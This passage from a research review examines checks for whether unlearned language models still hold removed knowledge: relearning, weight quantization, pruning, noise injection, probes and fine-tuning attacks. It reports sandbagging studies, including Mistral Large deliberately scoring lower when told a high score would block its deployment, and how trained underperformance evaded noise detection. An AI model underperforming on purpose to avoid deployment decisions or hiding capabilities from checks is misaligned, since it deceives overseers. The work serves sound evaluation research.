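Most studies of relearning have no filtered model to compare with. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each model with its own earlier state. They call forgetting reversible if relearning brings the forget-set score nearly back to the original, and catastrophic if the model also gets worse on the material it should keep. Ideally, unlearning would be irreversible but not catastrophic. They use no more text for relearning than the forget set contains.

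The main experiments used Yi-6B, an open model, with arXiv abstracts and GitHub code as the material to forget. They applied 100 consecutive unlearning requests by gradient ascent, testing several unlearning rates, then retrained the model on the forgotten material.

| Unlearning rate | Forget set after unlearning | Retained after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retained after relearning |
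|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | – | – |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The model recovered everything after unlearning at the two lower rates, and almost nothing after unlearning at the highest. The failure in the last row is poor evidence that unlearning removed the target knowledge, because the model had lost everything else as well. The damage was detectable before relearning, since unlearning at the highest rate had moved the activations more than ten times as far from the original model's as unlearning at the middle rate.

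In Xu and colleagues' most striking case, unlearning at a learning rate of 0.000006 reduced the score on the forget set to zero. Storing each weight in four bits left the score at zero, and paraphrased inputs, a jailbreak and five examples from the forget set raised it to at most 0.03%. Relearning raised it to 78.2%. An assessor who skipped relearning would have concluded that the knowledge was absent.

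The case is weaker evidence for relearning than it first appears. At the slightly lower rate in the table, the score on retained material had fallen from 65.5% to 6.2%, so this model was probably close to useless on every subject. The experiment therefore doesn't show that prompts and compression would miss well-hidden knowledge in a working model.

Recovery in the same model also depended on the relearning material. Relearning on a tenth as much text as the forget set restored the score to 67.3% when that text came from the forget set, and restored almost nothing when it was retained or unrelated text. With the full amount, the score reached 79.2% with forget-set text, 75.9% with retained text and 65.7% with unrelated text. Unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts, so it must have repaired abilities that were still in the weights. It is harder to say whether those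 include memories of the abstracts, because a model that had never seen them could probably predict a fair amount of an ordinary abstract or program, and Xu and colleagues did not put such a model through the same relearning.

Some models scored higher after relearning than they had before unlearning. One treated with a variant of NPO reached 83.8% on the forget set, five points above the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning can itself act as useful training. A simpler explanation is that the model had just been trained on the test material again.

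They also report a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting. A version of gradient difference that changes only the most influential weights cut the forget-set score from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. However, the retained score had also fallen by 14 points, and this test did not train on any of the forgotten material, a tenth of which had been enough for recovery in the main experiments.

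### Relearning in image models

Image models offer cleaner comparisons because researchers can retrain a small classifier from scratch many times. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, then tried to make the classifiers forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After unlearning, accuracy on those 500 was about 50%, the same as for a model retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on only the retained pictures. With several unlearning methods, the treated model's accuracy on the 500 rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at about 50%.

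This is as clear a sign of suppression as the field has, but it depends on which pictures are used. When Siddiqui and colleagues used typical aeroplanes, the retrained model recognised them from the start, so there was no gap to measure. Facts that are easy to guess cause the same problem in language models.

The recovery of a whole class is harder to interpret. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found that a classifier trained to forget a class still groups that class's pictures together internally. Brief fine-tuning on a few pictures mostly failed to bring the class back. But they did recover it by averaging the activations for a few pictures, sometimes just one, and writing the result into the classifier's last layer as the pattern for that class.

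A model can quickly learn a class it has no memory of, so fast recovery doesn't show that the class was still there. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies the same method to models retrained without the class. Across ten forgotten classes, their accuracy rose from 0% to an average of 70%, compared with 85% for the original models. The results for individual classes ranged from 39% to 86%. Most of the recovery therefore requires no memory of the class. A model that has learned to tell many kinds of picture apart can usually pick out a new kind after a few examples.

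*UNO* (2025) compares image generators that have unlearned a kind of image with generators retrained without it. Each was then trained on 20 pictures of that kind for 50 steps to bring the ability back. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. These are single runs, but they suggest that an unlearning method's success on one dataset is a poor guide to its success on another.

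### What a fast or slow return can mean

The picture classifiers raise the most serious objection to the relearning ratio in language models, which is that the treated model may be better at learning the subject in general. If it was trained on more biology than the reference model, it will learn any fact in biology faster, including facts that neither model has seen. That speed would come from the original model's broader training, even if no particular fact survived the treatment.

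An assessor can check whether the treated model is simply faster at learning new material by teaching both models new facts in the same field, such as findings published after their training ended. If the reference needs 8,000 examples and the treated model needs 4,000, the treated model learns new material twice as fast. If the reference also needed 40 times as many examples to learn the removed facts, faster learning accounts for a factor of 2 and leaves a factor of 20 to explain. This correction assumes that the new facts are about as hard to learn as the removed ones, so a small remaining difference is only weak evidence of suppression.

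Another objection is that fast relearning shows only that the treated model's weights are close to the original ones. Siddiqui and colleagues found good evidence of this closeness. The unlearning methods that moved the weights least were generally the easiest to reverse. With several of these methods, mixing the weights of the original and treated models in any proportion still gave a working classifier, while mixing the original with a retrained model gave a much worse one. Two methods that deliberately moved the weights further resisted relearning much better, but made the model somewhat less accurate on new pictures.

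This objection matters little for anyone who can fine-tune the model. It matters more when users can only chat with the model, because a high relearning ratio alone doesn't show that they could access the capability.

A low ratio can also mislead, because heavy damage can slow relearning, as in Xu and colleagues' highest-rate run, and so can a treatment designed to resist it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models on filtered text while periodically making them worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. These models then needed between 3 and 20 times as many tokens as ordinary filtered models to learn to predict medical papers. At a billion parameters, they needed 2.09 million tokens against 0.10 million, a relearning ratio of about 0.05. This is evidence that such training makes a subject harder to learn, which is useful in itself. But a ratio far below 1 measures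 resistance to learning, because a model can't know less about a subject than one that was never taught it.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes an unlearning method explicitly designed to slow relearning. A model trained this way may pass this check while retaining some of the capability, which another check might still find. It also helps to test how quickly the model learns new facts in the same field, because a model that is slow to learn those too is probably resistant to training or damaged.

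### Cost

The relearning runs are fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues ran theirs in about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. A smaller check could cover the treated model, the original and the reference, with five learning rates and three seeds each, for a total of 45 runs. With up to 8,000 examples of 150 tokens per run, these would process up to 54 million tokens, which would take one GPU perhaps eight hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. Testing the model at each point on the curve would require additional compute.

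Training the reference model takes far more compute than fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained each filtered model on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as in their longest fine-tuning run. If the assessor uses a substitute that takes less compute, such as a smaller model, the ratio may partly reflect the difference between the substitute and the model being tested.

She also needs the removed material, and either the weights or a fine-tuning service that accepts that material. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to build, even though they are harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues think that the difficulty of getting good training material may be a bigger obstacle to restoring a dangerous capability than the price of computing. The same difficulty limits an assessor. In hazardous subjects she should run the check on harmless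 stand-ins, so her result is an estimate for the capability that concerns her.

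## Compressing, pruning or adding noise to the weights

An assessor who lacks the material for relearning can instead change the model's weights without training, by rounding them, deleting some or adding random numbers, and then ask her questions again. These changes add no information about the subject, so if the model then answers much better than a reference model that was never taught the subject and went through the same change, the answers were already in its weights.

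Compressing, pruning or adding noise to a model's weights damages the model a little. This can reveal a suppressed capability only if it damages the suppression more than the capability.

### What each change has to disturb

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits by rounding each one to a grid. In the simplest version, with $N$ bits per weight,

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

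If the largest weight is 1.6, four-bit quantization has a grid step $\Delta$ of 0.2. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.55. Both values round to 0.6, so quantization erases the change. With eight bits the step is 0.0125. The two values then round to 0.525 and 0.55, and most of the change survives.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, argue that most unlearning is vulnerable to quantization because developers keep the weight changes small to protect the model's other abilities. Common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B at up to 0.0003. A change smaller than the grid step can still survive rounding, although the paper says it can't. With a grid step of 0.2, for example, a weight that moves from 0.49 to 0.52 crosses the boundary at 0.5, so it rounds to 0.6 instead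 of 0.4. If weights are spread evenly between grid values, a change of 0.03 crosses a boundary about 15% of the time. Rounding therefore deletes most of the changes and enlarges the rest, and what remains may no longer suppress the answer.

Pruning sets weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.01 to 0.04 and pruning deletes everything below 0.05, the weight ends up at 0, close to where it started. This restores an ability if unlearning mostly changed small weights and the knowledge is stored in larger ones. Pruning can also remove the ability itself. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) uses pruning to remove a skill, deleting 2% of the units in a model's feed-forward layers at a time, chosen for their importance to that skill.

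Random noise can't reverse unlearning in the same way. Suppose unlearning changes each of 7 billion weights by 0.00002. Together these changes move the model a distance of 1.7 in one direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight moves the model about 84, but only about 0.001 along that direction. Noise can restore an ability only by breaking the mechanism that suppresses it, such as a learned habit of answering badly, before it breaks the ability itself.

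### Four-bit compression after unlearning

Zhang and colleagues found the effect on MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether models can forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. MUSE provides an original model and a reference model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten. The researchers applied gradient ascent or NPO to the original model. To preserve the material it should keep, they also either trained it further on that material or penalized it for drifting from the original model's predictions. Gradient ascent combined with this further training is called gradient difference.

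On average, the treated models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after 4-bit compression. Eight-bit compression had almost no effect, as expected, since it rounds the weights less coarsely.

The 83% is a share of the original model's score. After compression, the reference for the news articles scored 18.5 on reciting them and the original scored 34.2, so a model with no memory of the articles would appear to have kept 54%. The result for the novels is clearer. The table shows how closely each model's continuation of a passage matched the real text, from 0 to 100. The recovery fractions use the scores of the compressed original and the compressed reference.

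| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit | Recovery fraction at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 1 |
| Never-taught | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 0.86 |
| NPO, further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 0.73 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 0.80 |

No model could recite a novel this well by guessing, so the text must have stayed in the weights of at least three of the four treated models. The fourth, treated with gradient difference, still couldn't recite the novels after compression, but its score on questions about them rose from 2.9 to 33.7. On the same questions, the compressed original model scored 36.8 and the compressed reference model scored 24.1.

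Compression also repaired general damage, because rounding largely turned the treated model back into the original. With NPO and the drift penalty, the score on questions about the material to keep rose from 35.1 to 50.4, nearly matching the compressed original's 50.5.

Two more advanced rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which use a sample of general text to reduce rounding errors, gave nearly the same results on the news articles. Zhang and colleagues also tested a form of refusal tuning on questions about famous people. Compression raised the tuned model's score on direct questions from 25.7 to 47.3 but lowered its score on fill-in-the-blank questions from 76.6 to 66.6. The refusals had hidden few of the fill-in-the-blank answers, so compression had little to recover in that format and mainly damaged the model's performance.

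### Replications, and treatments that survive compression

In 2026 a researcher repeated the test on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added pruning. The original model gave the right answer about the forgotten authors an average probability of 0.992, and the never-taught reference gave it 0.104.

| Treatment | Before | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
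| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Deleting the smallest 30% of the weights restored nearly all the suppressed material, and the models still did well on other material. SimNPO was the hardest to reverse, probably because it had changed the weights about twice as much as gradient difference and more than three times as much as RMU.

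The researcher also found that unlearning had concentrated its largest changes in small weights, which pruning deletes first. In one type of layer, 76% of gradient difference's largest changes were in the smallest tenth of the weights. For RMU it was only 23%, yet pruning 20% of the weights undid both treatments almost equally, so the location of the changes can't fully explain the effect. This small project has not been reviewed, and its write-up misstates the size of TOFU and gives no scores for a compressed or pruned reference model. But a rise from below 0.1 to above 0.9 is far too large to be ordinary variation.

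The effects of some unlearning treatments survive compression, including those of LUNAR, which heavily changes one set of weights instead of slightly changing most of them. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that 4-bit compression recovered little of the forgotten knowledge in a Llama 2 model treated with LUNAR and none in a Gemma model, and made a Qwen model forget more. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery for its own method, only some general loss of ability at four bits.

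Developers can also design a treatment to withstand rounding. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold but changed only the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. With gradient ascent and the drift penalty, this cut the compressed model's recitation score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, but its score on retained questions also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and puts the change into a small set of added weights, where it is large enough to survive rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) trains the model so that small shifts in its weights don't bring the answers back.

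All three defences aim to make the change survive rounding. A change that survives rounding may still leave the knowledge in the weights, so passing a compression test after one of these treatments is little evidence that the capability is absent.

### Noise and deliberate underperformance

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed adding noise to a model's weights to test whether it underperforms on purpose. They varied the noise strength from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated this with five random seeds. They then divided the best score by the score without noise to get an improvement ratio.

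Models that were not underperforming had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Models instructed to answer badly had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3, and two password-locked models had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. The most realistic case was Mistral Large, which was not told to underperform, but its prompt included a developer's note saying that a high arithmetic score would prevent its deployment. It solved 20 of 30 school mathematics problems, while two noisy versions solved all 30. Thirty problems is a small test. The underperformance also stopped when Tice and colleagues removed one phrase about monitoring from the prompt.

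The improvement ratio can exaggerate what noise recovers. If a model deliberately avoids the right option and scores 5% on four-choice questions, noise that reduces it to guessing raises its score to 25%. That is a ratio of 5, although the model still can't use anything it knows. The original 5% is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the ratio, because it is far below chance.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform on certain tasks and another team tried to identify them. Afterwards, the researchers added noise to the two underperforming models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where it was performing well. Both figures fall within the range that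 Tice and colleagues found for honest models. Noise often improved performance even when the models had the password and were not underperforming. Taylor and colleagues knew which models were underperforming during this test, so an assessor who didn't know would probably do worse.

They had seen ratios of about 2 in models that were only instructed to underperform. Training probably makes underperformance more firmly fixed than a prompt does. *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a forum post, calls noise "surprisingly ineffective" as an aid to training that rewards a model's best attempts. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reports that its targeted change to the activations works better than noise on password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Noise is still a common comparison method, for instance in *Eliciting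 sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. On current evidence, though, it is the weakest of the three changes.

### Running the check

The main risk is mistaking luck for recovery, because the assessor tries many versions of a model and looks for the best one. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses on 200 four-choice questions. It will average 25%, but if 50 noisy copies each guess afresh, the best will score about 32%. That is an improvement ratio of 1.28, higher than some of the ratios in Tice and colleagues' underperforming models. A sound procedure guards against this:

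1. Prepare the treated model, the original and the never-taught reference, or untaught control facts in its place.
2. Compress each model to eight and four bits with two rounding methods. Separately, prune the smallest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its weights, and add noise at ten strengths with five seeds each. This gives 58 versions of each model.
3. Ask every version the forget questions and a set of control tasks that the treatment should not have affected.
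4. Discard any setting at which the original model loses more than a quarter of its score, because the damage could hide a real recovery.
5. Choose each model's best setting on half the questions and report its score on the other half.

She can then count a gain as real if two conditions hold on the second half of the questions. After the same change to both models, the treated model must beat the reference by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Its gain must also exceed any gain by the reference or on the control tasks when she chose their settings in the same way. A real recovery should also appear with several noise seeds or at neighbouring compression levels.

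Comparing with the reference matters because compression alone shifts scores. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compressing a MUSE reference to four bits moved its four forgetting scores by between −5.9 and +2.8 points. One of the treated model's scores rose by 9.4 points, but this is not good evidence of recovery, because it reached only 28.8, below the compressed reference's 35.4. Zhang and colleagues' NPO model scored 70.9 against the reference's 13.6, far more than ordinary variation would explain.

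An assessor testing a pruned model should sample several answers to each question before counting the question as failed. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined 560 questions that pruned models got wrong under greedy decoding. For 30% of them, at least one of ten sampled answers was correct. The assessor should give the reference model the same number of attempts.

### Cost, and what a failure is worth

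The check needs the weights but no training data, and it takes little computation. With 1,000 questions of 150 tokens each, 58 versions of each of three models would process about 26 million tokens, which would take one data-centre GPU perhaps two hours if the models have 8 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues' full sweep, with about 500 versions of each model, would take nearly nine times as long. Long tasks in which a model works through many steps take far more computation.

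Compressing, pruning or adding noise to the weights is very unlikely to teach the model the answers. Rounding and pruning by size follow fixed rules, and random noise contains no facts. Picking whichever of 500 noisy versions does best on the test questions adds at most nine bits of information, about as much as the answers to four or five four-choice questions.

Clearly recovering a capability is therefore strong evidence that it was suppressed, but failing to recover it is weak evidence that it is absent. Four-bit compression recovered nothing from Xu and colleagues' Yi-6B model, although relearning restored its score. Compression also recovered little from the Llama 2 model treated with LUNAR, but shifting the activations worked on another model treated with LUNAR.

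Models are also compressed in ordinary use. *DurableUn* (2026) describes low-bit deployment as standard practice, and anyone who downloads an open model can compress it to run on a home computer. A developer could test an unlearned model at full precision, find that it fails questions on the unlearned topic, and then release a 4-bit version that answers them. The assessor should therefore run the capability evaluation itself on every version that people will use, with the same rounding method used for release. She should also test the full-precision model, because compression lowered the original models' scores in most of these experiments, so testing only the 4-bit version could understate what the model can do.

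## How the checks compare when the answer is known

An assessor can test a check by running it on models whose capabilities she already knows. She needs some models that have the capability but don't show it, to measure the check's sensitivity, or how often it finds the capability. She also needs some that never learned it, to measure how often the check reports the capability by mistake.

Researchers seldom have many models known to have a hidden capability, so their estimates of a check's sensitivity are rough. If a check finds the hidden capability in all ten models tested, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, because a check with that sensitivity would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

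### Taught, suppressed and never-taught models

Kaleem's study of the birthplaces of invented people includes all the kinds of model this comparison requires. Kaleem trained the taught models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B (596 million), on 108 of the people until they answered almost every question correctly. The never-taught references trained only on the 60 people the treated models were meant to remember. To make the suppressed models, Kaleem froze the lower layers before applying NPO, so only the last layer could change in some models and about the top quarter of the layers in others. The birthplaces therefore remain in the frozen layers.

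Any check can distinguish a badly damaged model from an undamaged one, so Kaleem compared only models that had forgotten the birthplaces without much damage. Each model had to answer no more than 15% of the forget questions correctly, keep at least 80% of the taught model's score on the people to remember, and have a perplexity no more than 1.2 times the taught model's.

Each check gives every one of the 48 forgotten people a score, such as the log-probability of the right city. To see how well the scores separate two models, Kaleem uses the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. If the treated model's scores are $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and the reference's are $b_1,\dots,b_n$, then

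$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_i>b_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=b_j]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the chance that a random person scores higher in the treated model than a random person does in the reference, with ties counting as half. For example, if the treated model's scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the reference's are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the treated model wins eight of the nine pairs and the AUROC is 0.89. As before, 0.5 means no difference. A value near 0 separates the models as well as a value near 1, but with the treated model scoring lower.

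The models' answers barely distinguished the suppressed models from the references, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 on the wording used in training and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrases. Other checks did much better, as the "Suppressed" column shows.

| Check | Suppressed | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (last layer, except a range of layers for NPO on GPT-2) | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
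| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning on half the forgotten people, testing on the rest | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the right answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The suppressed models suit the logit lens particularly well, because it reads layers that Kaleem froze. The last-layer probe had a harder test, since NPO had changed that layer. Kaleem calls the fine-tuning check "relearning", but it is closer to Deeb and Roger's split-facts test, because the model never trains on the people it is tested on.

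For models treated with ordinary NPO or RMU, Kaleem concludes that the two checks contradict each other, because fine-tuning finds traces of the birthplaces and the probes don't. The evidence is good for RMU, where the AUROC was 0.50 with the probe and 0.82 with fine-tuning. It is weaker for NPO on Qwen3, where the two checks gave almost the same AUROC. With 48 people in each group, two equivalent models would give an AUROC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests, so neither NPO result is clearly different from chance.

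The argument for NPO on Qwen3 rests instead on average scores, which Kaleem places on a scale from 0 for the reference to 1 for the taught model. The NPO models score 0.01 to 0.11 with a probe and 0.70 to 0.84 with fine-tuning. But Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the reference and the taught model have similar scores. RMU scored 3.2, probably because the taught model already knew the answers and had little to gain from fine-tuning. Kaleem also ran the fine-tuning check on only one reference, so the results don't show how much references differ by chance.

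The log-probability of the right answer distinguished every unlearned model from the reference, and it was always lower in the unlearned model. On GPT-2, the reference assigned the right city an average log-probability of −9 nats, and the two NPO models assigned it −33 and −36. Some of this drop is general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability of the right answers by 10 to 17 nats for the 48 people whom no model had learned. For the forgotten people, it fell by another 8 to 32 nats.

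Kaleem presents this as the phenomenon Yang and Yeung reported, but the signs are opposite. Yang and Yeung's 2.82 nats was a lower loss than for facts never learned, so their models still partly knew the right answers and gave them too much probability, while Kaleem's models gave the right answers too little.

The low log-probabilities don't distinguish suppression from absence, because Kaleem had no model that had actually lost the facts through unlearning. They do show that someone has trained the model against those answers, which is useful to know if the developer hasn't disclosed it.

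Known cases can also expose a bad check. An earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study counted unlearning as having targeted the right facts if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far on the forget set as on control questions. A procedure that provably removes all linear information about the cities from GPT-2's activations failed this test, while a suppressed Qwen3 model in which only the last layer had changed passed. In the same version, a programming error made the taught GPT-2 model appear to know 38% of the forget set when it knew all of it. Assessors can catch errors like this by first running their check on a model that certainly has the capability.

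These results come from two very small models and cover only one-token facts about 48 people the models were trained to forget. Freezing the lower layers is also only one way to hide knowledge. Gradient difference did not meet Kaleem's conditions on either model, and RMU met them only on Qwen3. Most of the NPO runs on Qwen3 met them only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on damage in response to the first results.

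### Whether ordinary scores can tell who learned the facts

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well common scoring methods work when nothing is hidden. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU facts, presented as biographies or differently worded questions, and 30 on similar text without those facts. They used AUROC to measure how well each of 12 scoring methods separated the two groups.

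The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of false answers and a true one, did best, at 0.95. ROUGE, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, reached only 0.79, so in about one pair in five, a model that had never seen the facts would outscore one that had learned them. Adding a jailbreak prompt raised the ROUGE result only to 0.83. The probability of a paraphrased answer did worst, at 0.71.

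Extraction strength, which scored 0.92, resembles a prefilling test. It measures how little of the right answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. But none of the 60 models was suppressed, so the score reflects how well the method separates taught from untaught models, not how often it would find hidden knowledge.

Dorna and colleagues then took about 400 unlearned models and selected, for each scoring method, those that seemed to have forgotten the facts without losing more than a fifth of their general ability. They trained them on the forget set and compared the gain in each score with a never-taught model's gain:

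$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the never-taught model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\,1\right).$$

With ROUGE, $R$ was 0.48, so the unlearned models typically gained about twice as much from the same training. Compressing the models to four bits hardly changed their ROUGE scores but raised the probability they gave to the right answer. An assessor who compressed a model and looked only at its written answers could therefore miss a recovery that was visible in the probabilities. Dorna and colleagues also tried probing, but the probed models scored so poorly on every measure that no pattern emerged.

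The ranking of scoring methods may not hold for other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the comparison with 13 scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images as well as text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first overall and ROUGE second. Fill-in-the-blank and classification questions were poor at separating taught from untaught models.

### From one model to sixty-five

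Researchers cannot build a never-taught version of a large model for every experiment, so most comparisons on larger models use only the original model as the known case. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) is an early example. Lynch, Guo and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier works on removing knowledge and found that none had tested in another language or with a jailbreak, and only one had tried fine-tuning. They ran eight tests on a Llama-2-7B chat model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Those researchers had asked GPT-4 to grade how much familiarity with the books the model's text showed, and it scored 77% below the original model.

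Jailbreaks and short summaries of the story raised the treated model's grade modestly. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian lowered both models' grades, and the treated model still scored below the original. Fine-tuning the treated model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought its grade close to the original's, although it could also have learned something new from those sentences.

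Results changed most when the test asked for something other than a continuation of the story. The treated model did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia, and a linear probe read the answers to easy two-choice questions equally well from both models. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the way continuations were graded made the treatment look more effective, because the treatment had trained the model to avoid words specific to Harry Potter. An assessor should therefore change the measure as well as the prompt. However, the eight tests covered only one treated model and had no reference model that was never taught the material, so they don't provide a sensitivity figure for any of the tests.

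Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran a much larger comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge and saved each model at eight stages of training. With one model from earlier work, this gave 65 models. They tried eleven ways of bringing the knowledge back. Five changed the prompt, and the other six changed the activations, pruned the weights or fine-tuned the model.

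The table shows the best version of some of the models. The scores are for the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Treatment | After treatment | Best prompt method | Best change to activations or weights | Writing quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit-breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
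| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

An assessor using only prompts would have seen little sign that the circuit-broken model retained any biology knowledge. The model treated with TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, withstood the checks best, but it could barely write, so its resistance is weak evidence that it had lost biology knowledge in particular.

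The prompt figures are not an upper limit either, since Łucki and colleagues' optimised string recovered far more from a different model treated with RMU. Che and colleagues also tried many-example prompts and translated questions, but left both out of the comparison because they consistently failed. Their paper reports no test of prefilling.

The high scores after fine-tuning probably come from knowledge the models already had. A single update on 64 documents of harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one update can't teach a model that much biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which lacked the knowledge, resisted about 10,000 steps of training on hazardous text. Learning from the training material can't be ruled out entirely, because some runs used hazardous biology papers and no never-taught model went through the same training.

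For each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning runs with the best of the five prompt methods, and fine-tuning did as well or better on 64. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then supplied a prompt method that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. So if fine-tuning fails to bring out a capability, that is fairly good evidence that prompts would fail too, but if prompts fail, that is poor evidence that fine-tuning would.

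The team also examined how much the eleven methods duplicate one another. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each method, giving more weight to models that had lost the biology without losing other abilities. They then ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of columns that account for most of the differences between rows. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation. The prompt methods were especially alike, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so an assessor who has already run two prompt searches will probably learn more from pruning or fine-tuning than from a third.

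Nearly all of the 65 models are successive stages of eight training runs on the same original model, so the set is less varied than it may seem. The gain in a model's WMDP score from fine-tuning was also a weak guide to its results on the UK institute's own biology questions.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models from other developers and researchers, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. This time they measured willingness to comply, not whether the answers were correct. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt methods on eight of the nine models. The exception was a model whose developer had trained it to comply with everything, so there was little left to unlock. But a private multi-turn prompt method generally did at least as well as fine-tuning, so fine-tuning does not always give an upper limit on what prompts can achieve against refusal training.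 Three components explained 96% of the variation, though this is less striking with only nine models.

### What each method costs to prepare

Che and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes needed to prepare each method. A forward pass runs text through the model once, and a backward pass computes how to change the input, activations or weights to improve the result.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
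|---|---|---|
| Prompt search guided by gradients (GCG) | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| Prompt search guided by gradients (AutoPrompt) | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| Prompt search using a second model (PAIR) | 1,920 | 0 |
| Prompt search guided by word probabilities (BEAST) | 630 | 0 |
| Prompt written by a person | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusting the embeddings (the numbers that represent the input tokens) | 600 | 600 |
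| Adjusting activations at a middle layer | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning (each of three kinds) | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The fine-tuning figures are too low. The paper reports that no run took more than 16 steps or 128 examples, but its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. Each step also processes up to 64 documents. If each document counts as a separate pass, the runs on unlearned models took between 64 and 800 forward passes and as many backward passes, about the same as adjusting the activations.

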